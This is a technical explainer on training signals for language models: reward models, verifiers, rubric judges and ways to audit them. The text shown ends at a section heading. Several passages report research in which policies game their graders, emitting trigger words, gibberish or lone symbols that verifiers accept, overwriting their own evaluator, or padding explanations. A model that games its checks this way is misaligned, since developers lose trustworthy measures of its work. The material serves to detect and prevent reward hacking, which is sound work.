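# When a learned reward model is the wrong tool for shaping language model behaviour

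## What a reward model is and what else can supply the training signal

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number predicting how much people would like the answer. Developers use reward models in post-training, which turns a language model trained only to predict internet text into an assistant that follows instructions. Researchers call the language model being trained the policy. It can give many answers to the same prompt, and post-training makes the better ones more likely. This requires a signal that ranks one answer above another.

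A reward model is only one possible source of the training signal. For an arithmetic problem, a short program can compare the final answer with the known one. For a letter that must mention a deadline and stay under 200 words, someone can check it against a list of requirements. Neither method works very well for a message of condolence, where the obvious signal is people's judgments. The developer has to decide which signal to use for which tasks, and a bad choice can go unnoticed for a long time because the score keeps rising whether or not the answers improve. That score is called the proxy reward, and the quality the developer wants is the intended reward. If training optimises the proxy reward hard enough, the intended reward can start to fall, which is known as overoptimisation.

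### From comparisons to scores

The standard pipeline, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), took its familiar form with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts. Fine-tuning on these demonstrations produced the starting policy. For another 33,000 prompts, the contractors ranked between four and nine sampled answers from best to worst. Each ranking yielded several pairwise comparisons, from six for four answers to 36 for nine.

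The reward model itself started as a language model. The team removed the final layer, which scores candidate next words, and put in a layer that outputs a single number. To fit that number to the rankings they used the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It gives each answer a score *r* and sets the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

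Suppose the network scores A at 1.5 and B at 0.5. The gap of 1 means the predicted chance that a rater picks A is about 73%. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the rater's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the rater picked A and 1.31 if the rater picked B, in which case the correction to the scores is 2.7 times as strong. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where the predicted probabilities fit the choices people made.

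Only the gap between two scores matters, as Lambert points out in *Reward Modeling*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give the same 73%. Since raters compare answers to the same prompt, the data do not fix a zero point for any prompt. A high score is therefore a prediction that people will prefer an answer to the other candidates, and the answer may still not be good enough to send. Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged zero, which sets a zero point overall but not for each prompt. The formula also assumes that preferences are consistent, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will tend to prefer A to C. Raheja and Pochhi (2026) note in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey of preference-learning methods, that real preferences violate both this assumption and the assumption that one score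 gap explains every choice.

InstructGPT's reward models predicted the choices of raters in their training groups 72.4% of the time and those of raters outside the groups 69.6% of the time. Pairs of training raters agreed 72.6% of the time. The models therefore predicted a rater's choice about as well as another rater would have, though they were still wrong on more than a quarter of the comparisons.

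### From scores to a changed policy

In the reinforcement learning step, the policy writes an answer, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. InstructGPT used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits the size of each update. With nothing else in place, the policy could drift towards answers that score well only because the reward model is mistaken about them. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and training maximises the average of

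$$r(x, y) - \beta \,\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

where *x* is the prompt, *y* the answer, and the fraction compares the answer's probability under the current policy with its probability at the start. An answer that has become ten times as likely has a log ratio of 2.3. The average of this log ratio over the policy's own answers is the KL divergence, which measures in nats (units of natural logarithm) how far the policy has moved. The developer chooses β, the price per nat.

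The choice of β strongly affects the result. Raheja and Pochhi give the objective's exact solution, which is to multiply each answer's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescale. Suppose the starting policy gives answers A and B equally often, and they have the earlier scores of 1.5 and 0.5. With β at 1, the best policy gives A 73% of the time, at a KL divergence of 0.11 nats. With β at 0.25, it gives A 98% of the time, at 0.60 nats, even though about a quarter of raters prefer B.

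Many recent recipes use group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) instead of PPO. PPO compares each answer's score with an expected score, which it needs a second network, the critic, to estimate. GRPO instead samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each score with the group's mean. If four answers score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5, their mean is 1.0, so training makes the first answer more likely, with a weight of 1, leaves the second alone, and makes the other two less likely, with a weight of 0.5 each. The technical report on the open model *GLM-5* (2026) only subtracts the mean; the usual version also divides by the spread of the group's scores. GRPO removes the critic but still needs a scorer, which may be a reward model or anything else that returns a number.

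*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how an Amazon team post-trained an open model with 106 billion parameters. The team dropped prompts that the policy already solved and, in most stages, prompts that it never solved, partly because the policy learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score.

A developer can also use a reward model without changing the policy's weights. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers to a prompt, scores them all and keeps the top one. With n at 16, every reply takes sixteen generations and sixteen scorings. That is a lot of computation for a product with many users but very little compared with a training run, so the method is a practical way to find out which answers a reward model scores highest. It still optimises against the same proxy, so the proxy's errors can still affect which answer is kept.

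### What reward models do well

The best argument for the method is that people can often recognise quality that they cannot define. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey written for statisticians, gives tone, politeness and creativity as examples, since none has a single correct answer and comparing two candidates is much easier than writing an ideal one. Lambert, in *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, contrasts a request for the sum of the primes below 20 with a request to explain opportunity cost. A program can check whether the sum is 77, but it has no answer key for the explanation, which can be clear or muddled, complete or patchy.

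Much of what people want from an assistant resembles the second prompt. Open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57% of prompts in the usage data behind InstructGPT, while classification and question answering made up about 18%. Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time, but that figure reflects both the demonstrations and the reward model. They preferred InstructGPT to the policy trained on demonstrations alone 73% of the time, which is a fairer measure of what the reward model added. Raters who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had. All of these results measure success by the same kind of judgment that the reward model had learned to predict, so they are good evidence that the method captures preferences and weaker evidence about anything raters overlook.

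The other advantage of a reward model is scale. Ouyang and colleagues collected human rankings once, then ran the reinforcement learning step on 31,000 further prompts with no human labels. A reward model scores each response in a single pass through the network, whereas a language model that writes out its reasoning before grading has to generate that text every time.

Some current recipes still score by preference, though not always with a reward model. Chang and colleagues trained their policy in eight stages and left the preference reward, which they describe as a judge on an open-ended objective, for the last. That stage raised the policy's win rate on the hard prompts of Arena-Hard v2 from 83.1% to 89.1%, and on the benchmark's creative writing prompts from 38.6% to 53.0%. These win rates come from a language model's judgments, not people's. On the creative writing prompts, the policy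 still scored below GLM-4.5-Air, the original developer's post-trained version of the same base model, which reached 60.3%.

### Reward model, judge, verifier, rubric

Sources use these words loosely, and the looseness hides differences that matter, since each signal needs different materials and fails in its own way.

| Signal | What produces the verdict | What the developer has to supply |
|---|---|---|
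| Reward model | A network fitted to people's (or another model's) judgments | Thousands of comparisons or ratings |
| Prompted judge | A general language model with grading instructions | A prompt |
| Verifier | An answer match, a unit test, a proof checker, or a language model that checks against a reference answer | Known answers or working tests |
| Rubric | Nothing by itself: a judge or verifier has to apply each criterion | A written list of weighted criteria |

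The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) uses "rule-based" reward model to mean a procedure that matches boxed maths answers and runs code against test cases. That procedure is a verifier, and it isn't fitted to any data. Conversely, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) uses "verifier" for the language model that grades answers against a rubric. "Generative reward model" is more confusing still, because it has two meanings. Lambert treats it as another name for a language model told to act as a judge, but in *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), a report on another open model, it means a network that developers fitted to preference pairs and that compares each answer with a fixed reference. By the definitions in the table, the Step 3.5 Flash network is a reward model, regardless of what it writes before giving its score.

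One recent system does not fit a single row of the table. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes dropping conventional reward models. Rule-based verifiers and test cases cover the tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, the policy itself grades answers against rubrics, and the developers train that grading ability by reinforcement learning with a small set of human annotations. They report robust scoring with far less labelling. Lambert finds that generative graders tend to trail ordinary reward models on benchmarks. Both may be right, because he compares accuracy on fixed test sets, while DeepSeek describes how well the grader worked in its own training runs. But DeepSeek's decision shows that a developer of large models can do without the standard pipeline even for tasks with no checkable answer.

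Replacing a reward model with another training signal does not remove the proxy problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that training optimises the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, which is different from having the quality the rubric was meant to describe. Unit tests that miss a case have the same problem. Signals differ in how large the gap is between what they reward and what the developer wants, and in how easily the developer can find that gap.

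### Which tests to run first

Most current recipes mix training signals. *Step 3.5 Flash* uses rule checkers for logic, code and instruction following, language-model verifiers for science questions, its reward model fitted to comparisons for open-ended tasks, and a rubric judge for research reports. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), which trains a model to simulate the environments that software agents work in, gives a rubric judge nine times the weight of rule-based checks. It keeps the rules to guard against reward hacking, which is behaviour that raises the score without serving the goal. *Rufus-Air* applies its rewards in sequence, starting with those that are hardest to game. It puts the preference reward last so that the policy trains for as little time as possible on a score it could exploit.

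A developer choosing a training signal can start with two questions that can be answered from a sample of the tasks, before paying raters. The first is whether a procedure can check the answer. If so, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains on that check and needs no reward model. The second is whether somebody can write the standard down. If so, a judge can apply it as a rubric, or, if the standard is simple enough, a prompted judge can work from a paragraph of instructions. The two questions overlap. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) treats RLVR as the special case of a rubric in which every criterion is verifiable.

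The next two questions are whether people can tell good outputs from bad ones in this task, and whether they agree enough for one score to represent them all. Answering them requires raters, but only for a small sample. If either answer is no, the developer can avoid paying for a full round of labelling, since more data of the same kind would not fix the problem. The remaining questions cost more to answer. Finding out what a reward model actually rewards requires a trained reward model. Finding out how much optimisation it can withstand, and whether it stays accurate as the policy changes, requires best-of-n experiments or training runs, with fresh judgments to check them against.

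Two further alternatives use human data without a separate scorer. Supervised fine-tuning trains the policy to imitate good answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains it on the comparisons themselves.

It is best to ask these questions about each kind of task rather than about the product as a whole. A customer-service assistant, for example, has to calculate refunds, which a program can check, and state the return policy whenever a customer asks about it, which a rubric can cover. It also has to calm down angry customers, and this is the only one of the three tasks that raises the question of whether people can judge the result.

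## Checking answers directly instead of scoring them

The refund in that example is checkable because the order record and the return policy determine one correct amount. To find out whether another task is checkable, a developer can take a few dozen real prompts and try to write down, for each, the reference a program would compare an answer with. The developer can then sample some answers, label them right or wrong by hand, and see whether the program's results match the labels. Many tasks fail at the first step because no reference exists. Others fail at the second because an answer can match the reference and still be no use to the person who asked.

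Most usable checks are one of four kinds.

| Check | What the developer has to supply | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Answer match | A reference answer for each prompt | Whether the reference is right and the working sound |
| Unit tests | Tests that run the code | Behaviour on inputs that no test covers |
| Proof checker | The problem in a formal language | Whether the formal statement captures the intended problem |
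| Format rule | A schema, a length limit or a list of required fields | Whether the content is right |

Even the strictest of these checks, the proof checker Lean, certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, points out that somebody still has to translate the problem into that statement correctly. One audit it cites reported 4,833 possible defects in five formal benchmarks, including statements so vacuous that proving them means nothing. Errors also affect ordinary reference answers, including about 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a standard coding benchmark.

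When no reference answer exists, the policy can supply one by sampling many answers and treating the most common as correct. This can work for a while but tends to fail over longer runs. In one study in the survey, only 37% of the majority answers were correct at the start of training, yet 92% of the rewards were, because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong majority. In another study, the accuracy of the rewards fell from about 80% to 48% within some 260 steps while the reward itself kept rising. A task therefore does not pass this test if its only reference is the policy's own most common answer.

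### How a check becomes a reward

RLVR uses the result of the check as the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If three of eight answers pass, GRPO subtracts the mean reward of 0.375, giving each passing answer a weight of 0.625 and each failing one −0.375. According to Gupta and Joshi, the name RLVR came from Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe, and DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, made the method popular. They also judge that DeepSeek was right to choose rules for R1 on the grounds that they resist hacking.

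DeepSeek had already used such checks alongside other rewards in DeepSeek-V3, preferring rules wherever a rule could check the answer. It called all the other rewards model-based, a label that covered two jobs. For questions with a free-form reference answer, the model judged whether the response matched it. For questions with no definitive answer, such as creative writing, the model had only the question and the response. In this report, the first job belongs to a model-based verifier and the second to a reward model. When something goes wrong, a developer can audit the verifier against the reference answers but has no comparable check for the reward model. To reduce the risk of reward hacking, DeepSeek trained its model on preference data that included the reasoning behind each reward.

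### Measuring a verifier's errors

A verifier can make two kinds of mistake. Its false-positive rate (FP) is the share of wrong answers that it accepts, and its false-negative rate (FN) is the share of right answers that it rejects. On average, then, a right answer earns a reward of 1 − FN and a wrong answer earns FP. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - FP - FN$$

which statisticians call Youden's index. It matters because GRPO subtracts the group's mean, so a reward that every answer receives has no effect. If a fraction *p* of the answers are right, the average weight on a right answer is *J*(1 − *p*) and the average weight on a wrong one is −*Jp*. With a perfect verifier, J is 1. At 0 the verdicts carry no information, and below 0 training favours wrong answers. The formula is exact only when the trainer subtracts the mean and stops there, since dividing by the group's spread, as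 the usual version of GRPO does, brings in a further factor.

Gupta and Joshi give figures for two verifiers on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of correct ones, so J, which is 1 minus the two error rates, was 0.90. A language-model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of correct ones, so J was 0.50. On average, updates using the language-model verifier would point in the same direction as those using the rule-based checker but be a little over half as strong.

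The gap looks worse on hard problems. Suppose the policy gets 100 of 1,000 attempts right and the error rates stay the same. The rule-based checker accepts 90 answers, all of them right. The language-model verifier accepts 84 right answers and 302 wrong ones, so 78% of the answers it rewards are wrong. Training can still make progress, because a right answer is two and a half times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one. But this relies on the errors being random, meaning that every wrong answer is equally likely to pass.

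Policies can learn even when many rewards are randomly wrong. When researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of questions, which puts J at 0.2, the open model Qwen2.5-7B still climbed from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, against 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, although J was 0.4 and the theory predicted only slower learning. The type of error can also matter slightly, even at the same J. In a coding experiment with J held at 0.3, the policy reached 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with clean rewards.

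### When the policy can find the error

J stops being a useful guide once an error depends on something that the policy can write. For example, a verifier might accept every answer containing the word "python" and judge all others perfectly. If 1% of the policy's wrong answers contain the word, the false-positive rate is 1% and J is 0.99, which looks excellent. But on a problem that the policy solves 10% of the time, including the word raises the chance of reward from 10% to 100%, so training makes the word more common. Once every answer contains it, every answer passes. The false-positive rate is then 100%, J is 0, and nothing in the reward pushes the policy back towards correct arithmetic.

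Gupta and Joshi describe almost exactly this experiment, run with a verifier for arithmetic tasks that accepted wrong answers containing "python". The policy solved 0.6% of problems at the first attempt, against 85.6% with a clean verifier. When the verifier instead accepted wrong answers that opened with "Certainly", the policy got stuck at 64.3%. The policy did not exploit a flaw that worked only half the time. The damage depended on how much extra reward the trigger earned and how often the policy already produced it. A developer therefore needs to know which wrong answers a verifier accepts as well as how many.

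Such flaws can arise without anyone planting them. In one training run against a language-model judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted as an answer. In another study, five of ten runs on maths problems collapsed, mostly into empty outputs.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give the clearest comparison of real verifiers in *From Accuracy to Robustness*. They first ran three rule-based maths checkers on answers from a strong reasoning model. On every dataset, at least 98% of the answers the checkers accepted were right. The checkers did worse on recall, the share of right answers that a checker accepts (1 − FN).

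| Rule-based checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The first four columns are maths datasets, and the last, WebInstruct-Verified, covers subjects such as physics and finance. A typical correct answer that was rejected was 45°, where the reference answer was π/4. On general science, two of the three checkers rejected more than half of the correct answers. A developer who moved a checker from maths to physics without measuring its accuracy again would lose much of the training signal and see no error message.

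Huang and colleagues then tried to recover the lost answers with a hybrid, in which a small language model rechecked whatever the rules rejected. This raises recall, but any wrong answer that the language model accepts now earns the reward. When the rechecking was done by an off-the-shelf model with 1.5 billion parameters, the trained policy averaged 57.3% on six maths benchmarks, against 55.0% with rules alone, and training took about a quarter longer.

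Fine-tuning that model for verification raised its recall on the answers that the rules had rejected from 0.49 to 0.62, and its precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, from 0.68 to 0.73. But the fine-tuned verifier failed during reinforcement learning. Its reward rose sharply after about 450 iterations while an oracle reward from GPT-4o fell, because the policy had learned to output a single symbol such as "{", or long stretches of gibberish, which the verifier accepted. The two rewards diverged at around step 400 on the Skywork-OR1 maths data and at around step 200 on general science. The science run ended at 35.9% on a graduate-level test, slightly below the policy's 36.4% before training. GPT-4o was a reasonable oracle here, although it is itself a language model, because its verdicts had agreed closely with two human annotators on 1,000 examples.

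Both of those second-opinion models were generative, meaning they write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, whereas discriminative verifiers give the verdict directly. To compare the two types, the researchers tested verifiers on 13 kinds of wrong answer, including empty symbols, gibberish and statements that the answer is correct. One generative model accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation. xVerify-3B-Ia, a discriminative verifier, accepted at most 1.1% of any of the main kinds. When the researchers trained a policy with it, its reward stayed within 0.004 of the oracle's. One training run is weak evidence, but it agrees with the results on wrong answers.

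The off-the-shelf model accepted empty symbols 23.6% of the time, but the policy never exploited this in training. Huang and colleagues suspect that their policy was too weak to find the flaw. If so, a verifier that worked in one project could fail in another with a stronger policy.

Code verifiers tend to err by accepting incorrect programs, because tests cover only some of what a program should do. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, in which an attacker allowed repeated attempts got a known-incorrect patch past the tests on 28.5% of the sampled tasks. The problem is worse when the policy can edit the tests. In one such experiment, the policy learned to overwrite its evaluator in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems legitimately, so tests should be stored where the policy cannot edit them.

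### Fuzzing the verifier before training

Software engineers look for bugs by feeding a program large numbers of awkward inputs, which they call fuzzing. Ray (2026), in *Before the Model Learns the Bug*, applies the idea to verifiers. It needs no policy and no GPU, and it comes down to five steps:

1. Write a set of tasks with known answers, and state exactly what counts as a pass, including the accepted formats.
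2. Generate answers that are wrong in ways a policy might stumble on, together with right answers in unusual forms, and label each one as it is made. For maths, the wrong answers might give the correct number first and then a different final answer. For code, they might hard-code the visible tests or print the expected text.
3. Run every answer through the verifier and through a stricter version of it, and log both verdicts.
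4. Calculate the false-positive and false-negative rates separately, and count the answers that the verifier could not parse.
5. Read the cases that the verifier accepts and the stricter version rejects, add a check for each type, and run the process again on fresh variations.

For a model-based verifier, the second step should include the symbols, gibberish and false assurances that worked in the experiments above.

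Ray tested the procedure on verifiers with deliberate bugs. A maths checker that accepted the first number it found passed 100 of 120 wrong answers. Requiring a marked final answer cut this to 28, a check for contradictory answers made no difference, and a tighter numerical tolerance brought it to zero. A validator for tool calls, which are structured requests that a model sends to other software, passed 437 of 500 wrong calls when it checked only for the required fields. Checking the values in those fields produced the biggest single gain. Adding checks one at a time lets a developer see which ones are worth having.

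Because Ray planted the bugs, these rates measure how much damage such bugs can do but are weak evidence of how common they are. The bugs are easy to find, though. A search that saw only the reward found an exploit in the maths checker within two queries in 94 of 100 trials, and reinforcement learning makes far more queries than that.

The fourth step covers parse failures because a verifier can seem strict when it is only failing to parse answers. In Ray's tests of existing open-source tools, a JSON validator accepted none of 80 bad tool calls, but it had failed to parse any of them. A maths checker called math-verify accepted 10 of 60 wrong answers, and in all 10 the right value appeared somewhere in the text without a proper final answer. A stricter checker accepted none of the 60, but it could parse only 76% of all the answers, compared with 90% for math-verify.

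### Auditing during training

Fuzzing covers only the mistakes that somebody thought to generate, so the developer still has to watch the training run, and the reward curve is little help. Suppose the verifier's acceptance rate rises from 60% to 80% during training, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong rises from 10% to 40%. The reward has then gone up by a third, even though correct answers have fallen from 54% of the total to 48%.

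Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) prove in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that more logging does not solve this. Their proof compares two worlds with the same verifier, one where every accepted answer is right and one where some are wrong. Training uses only the verdicts, which are identical in both worlds, so the two runs produce identical records of prompts, answers, rewards and gradients. A monitor that reads only those records cannot distinguish the two worlds. The proof assumes a fixed verifier with no false negatives and no other source of information about correctness, so it does not rule out a person noticing from their own knowledge that the answers have turned into gibberish.

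The remedy is to check a random sample of accepted answers against something better than the verifier, such as an expert or a much larger set of tests. The sample can be fairly small. If 200 sampled answers contain no errors, the error rate among all accepted answers is below about 1.5%, with 95% confidence. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring error rates on the policy's own outputs at the start and end of training, since a verifier's accuracy can drift as the policy changes.

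They also recommend a control run with random rewards. Random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for true rewards. Researchers still disagree about the cause. One explanation is that the model had already seen the benchmark, since it could reconstruct more than half of the problems from the first 60% of their text. Llama models gained little or got worse. A rising score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a verifier works, particularly when training a Qwen model.

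### Keeping a reward model as a supplement

Sometimes a check exists but rejects so many good answers that training on it alone wastes most of the data. This is the strongest reason to keep a reward model in a task that has a verifier. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) compared several verifiers on 750 answers to maths problems chosen because their answers are hard to check. The reward model was AceMath-7B-RM, built for maths, and the researchers set a threshold to turn its scores into verdicts. J is the recall minus the false-positive rate.

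| Verifier | Recall | False positives | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules: math_reward (Verl) | 10.1% | 0.3% | 0.10 |
| Rules: math_verify (Verl) | 68.4% | 0.0% | 0.68 |
| Rules: math_verify (library) | 38.6% | 1.6% | 0.37 |
| Generative verifier | 49.5% | 6.3% | 0.43 |
| Reward model, threshold 1 | 91.7% | 46.4% | 0.45 |
| Reward model, threshold 3 | 84.2% | 33.5% | 0.51 |
| Reward model, threshold 7 | 62.4% | 18.1% | 0.44 |

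Rule-based checkers range from nearly useless to better than every alternative, so the first thing to try is a different one. The reward model accepts many right answers that the rules miss, but it also accepts far too many wrong ones to be trusted alone.

The HERO method uses the reward model only to rank answers that got the same result from the verifier. It splits each group of answers into those that pass and those that fail, then rescales the reward model's scores within each part. With the range set at 0.05, failing answers get rewards between −0.05 and 0.05 and passing answers get between 0.95 and 1.05, so no failing answer can outscore a passing one. Suppose four answers all fail and the reward model scores them 4, 2, 1 and 0. Plain RLVR gives each of them zero, so the policy learns nothing from them. HERO gives them 0.05, 0, −0.025 and −0.05, so the policy learns to prefer the first.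 HERO also gives more weight to prompts on which the reward model's scores vary widely.

Tao and colleagues trained a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters on 2,000 easily checked problems. On tests with easily checked answers, it averaged 62.0% with HERO, 58.3% with the verifier alone and 56.4% with the reward model alone. On tests with hard-to-check answers, which GPT-4o graded, the averages were 66.3%, 57.1% and 54.6%.

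The gains shrank when the training problems were hard to check. On the easily checked tests, HERO reached 56.8%, the reward model alone 55.1%, and the verifier alone 47.4%, slightly below the 48.2% that the policy had scored before reinforcement learning. On data like this, a developer limited to one signal would have done better with the reward model. This is an exception to the advice to use a check whenever one exists, but a narrow one, because this reward model specialised in maths. A model fitted to general preferences might rank failed proofs by how confident they sound.

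The reward model also adds a safety risk. When every answer fails, its scores alone determine which answers become more likely, and a trainer that divides by the group's spread makes small score differences count as much as large ones. The narrow reward range limits this risk only in groups where some answers pass. Even so, a related experiment in Gupta and Joshi's survey is encouraging. When researchers used a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps, as the whole reward, a small policy's accuracy on school maths fell from 71% to 31%. The reward hacking did not appear when they used the model only for groups in which every answer had failed.

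If the reference answers are good but matching responses to them is unreliable, the developer can skip the verifier and reward the policy according to the probability it assigns to the reference answer after its own reasoning. In one study of general-domain questions, this signal ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one about 90% of the time, compared with 69% for a model-based verifier and 61% for rules. It still under-rewards correct answers that are worded differently from the reference.

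### Right answers with bad reasons

A verifier that checks the final answer does not check how the policy reached it. This may not matter for a refund, but it matters a good deal when a person will act on the explanation, as when a system blocks a payment and has to give a reason.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built a task in which a program can grade a model's reasons exactly. A set of access rules decides whether a software agent may take an action, based on ten features such as the tool, the user's role and earlier violations. The model has to explain each decision by citing the features responsible. Since there are only 124,416 combinations of feature values, a program can work out the smallest sets of features that settle each decision and compare them with the features cited.

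Before training anything, the researchers measured how often various verifiers preferred the worse of two explanations. A verifier that checked only the decision did so 50.4% of the time, no better than chance, because good and bad explanations of the same decision both state it correctly. In training with this verifier, the policy's decisions were right almost immediately. Because every answer then received full marks, the policy learned nothing from 137 of the 150 steps. Its score for citing the right features went from 0.731 to 0.714, a change within the margin of error. Training on the exact check raised the score to 0.838 in one run and 0.905 in another.

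Adding a check on the reasons can make results worse if the check is too lenient. One verifier checked whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The policy learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. The verifier's score reached 0.940 while the true score fell to 0.667. The researchers recommend that any such reward also penalise irrelevant reasons.

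These experiments used policies of up to about 4 billion parameters and one kind of task. In ten repeat runs with different software and models, the generous verifier did some damage every time, but always much less than in the original runs. The researchers could not explain the difference. The result about checking only the decision is better supported, because it rests on logic as much as measurement.

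A developer who has no exact program to grade the reasons can still run the same test by writing pairs of explanations in which one is clearly better and counting how often the verifier ranks the worse one higher. Arunkumar and colleagues ran it on a language model that picked out the features each explanation cited. The model ranked the pair wrongly 9% of the time, and a policy trained with it scored 0.865, about the same as the policies trained on the exact check.

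## Writing the standard down as rules or rubrics

When a reply has no single correct wording but its requirements can be stated, a developer can write them down as a rubric and have a language model judge each criterion. For example, a program cannot check a reply explaining a shop's return policy by matching it against a reference, but the shop can say what the reply has to contain and what it must not promise. The same is true of many medical answers, responses to requests with several explicit instructions, and decisions about when and how to refuse.

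To find out whether a task suits a rubric, the developer can ask two people who know the subject to write criteria for each of a few dozen real prompts, working separately and without seeing any answers. If their criteria mostly match, a rubric is worth trying. If the criteria have little in common, or rely on words like "helpful" and "natural", the standard is probably not clear enough yet.

### Writing the criteria

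*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calls for criteria that reflect expert knowledge, cover every important aspect of quality, carry weights, and make sense when judged one at a time. One example question is how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 because correcting the acidity too fast is risky. The rubric gives 5 points for applying the formula, 5 for recommending about 150, 4 for explaining why the first dose is only partial, and smaller amounts for showing the working and using the patient's data. A negative criterion deducts a point for not mentioning the risk of overcorrection.

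Criteria are easier to write when you have some bad answers to look at. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled answers of varying quality from four small models and had a larger model list the ways an answer could fail. They also had the larger model write checklists from the instruction alone. Comparing the two kinds of checklist by hand for 50 instructions, they preferred the ones based on sampled answers 56% of the time and the ones based on the instruction alone 38% of the time. The biggest difference was that 90% of items in the checklists based on sampled answers tested only one thing, compared with 68% in the others.

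Each criterion should test one thing, because judges tend to give credit when a response meets only half of a double requirement. For example, "Names the drug and warns about alcohol" should be two criteria. A program should check countable requirements, such as a word limit or a mandatory phrase. On FollowBench, a test of following instructions with several constraints, a policy trained with both programs and a judge met every constraint 75.3% of the time, compared with 73.6% for programs alone and 73.8% for the judge alone.

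### Turning verdicts into a reward

The judge marks each criterion *k* as met (*g* = 1) or not met (*g* = 0). Desired properties have positive weights *w* and faults have negative ones. A common formula, used in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, is

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

An answer therefore earns points for having the desired properties and for avoiding the faults, and the total always lies between 0 and 1. Suppose the shop scores a reply like this:

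| Criterion | Weight | Verdict | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| States the 30-day limit | 5 | Met | 5 |
| Says that the customer needs a receipt | 3 | Not met | 0 |
| Explains how to start a return | 2 | Met | 2 |
| Promises a refund that the policy does not allow | −2 | Not met | 2 |

The reply gets 9 points out of 12, or 0.75. If it tells the customer to "bring everything that came with the order", a lenient judge might count this as mentioning the receipt and raise the score to 1.0. The reply would then tie with one that does mention the receipt, and training on these scores would not favour the better reply.

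The weights are worth testing on a few imaginary replies before use. With these weights, a reply that meets all three positive criteria but promises a forbidden refund gets 10 out of 12, or 0.83, which beats the honest reply that left out the receipt. If the shop considers a false promise worse than an omission, it has to give the false promise a penalty larger than 3. With a weight of −4, the honest reply scores 0.79 and the false promise 0.71.

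Adjusting the criteria's weights further may not be worth much effort. Gunjal and colleagues labelled criteria as essential, important, optional or pitfalls, and tested the trained policies on HealthBench, a medical benchmark that scores answers against criteria written by doctors. Policies trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered the score to 34.9%, but removing the labels raised it to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls made no difference. They suspect that the pitfalls, which a language model had written, were too generic to catch real mistakes.

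Instead of adding up verdicts, the developer can show the judge the whole rubric and ask for one overall mark. This did slightly better in Gunjal and colleagues' experiments, and the developer doesn't have to choose numerical weights. But nobody can then count the judge's mistakes on each criterion, so errors like the one about the receipt are much harder to find.

Judges are also inconsistent, and a developer can reduce this by averaging repeated scores, as Viswanathan and colleagues did with 25 scores per item. Averaging reduces random noise but not bias, so a judge that scores long answers too highly will still do so on average. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of true quality, bias and noise, and defines reward hacking as training that increases the bias term.

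### Comparisons with reward models

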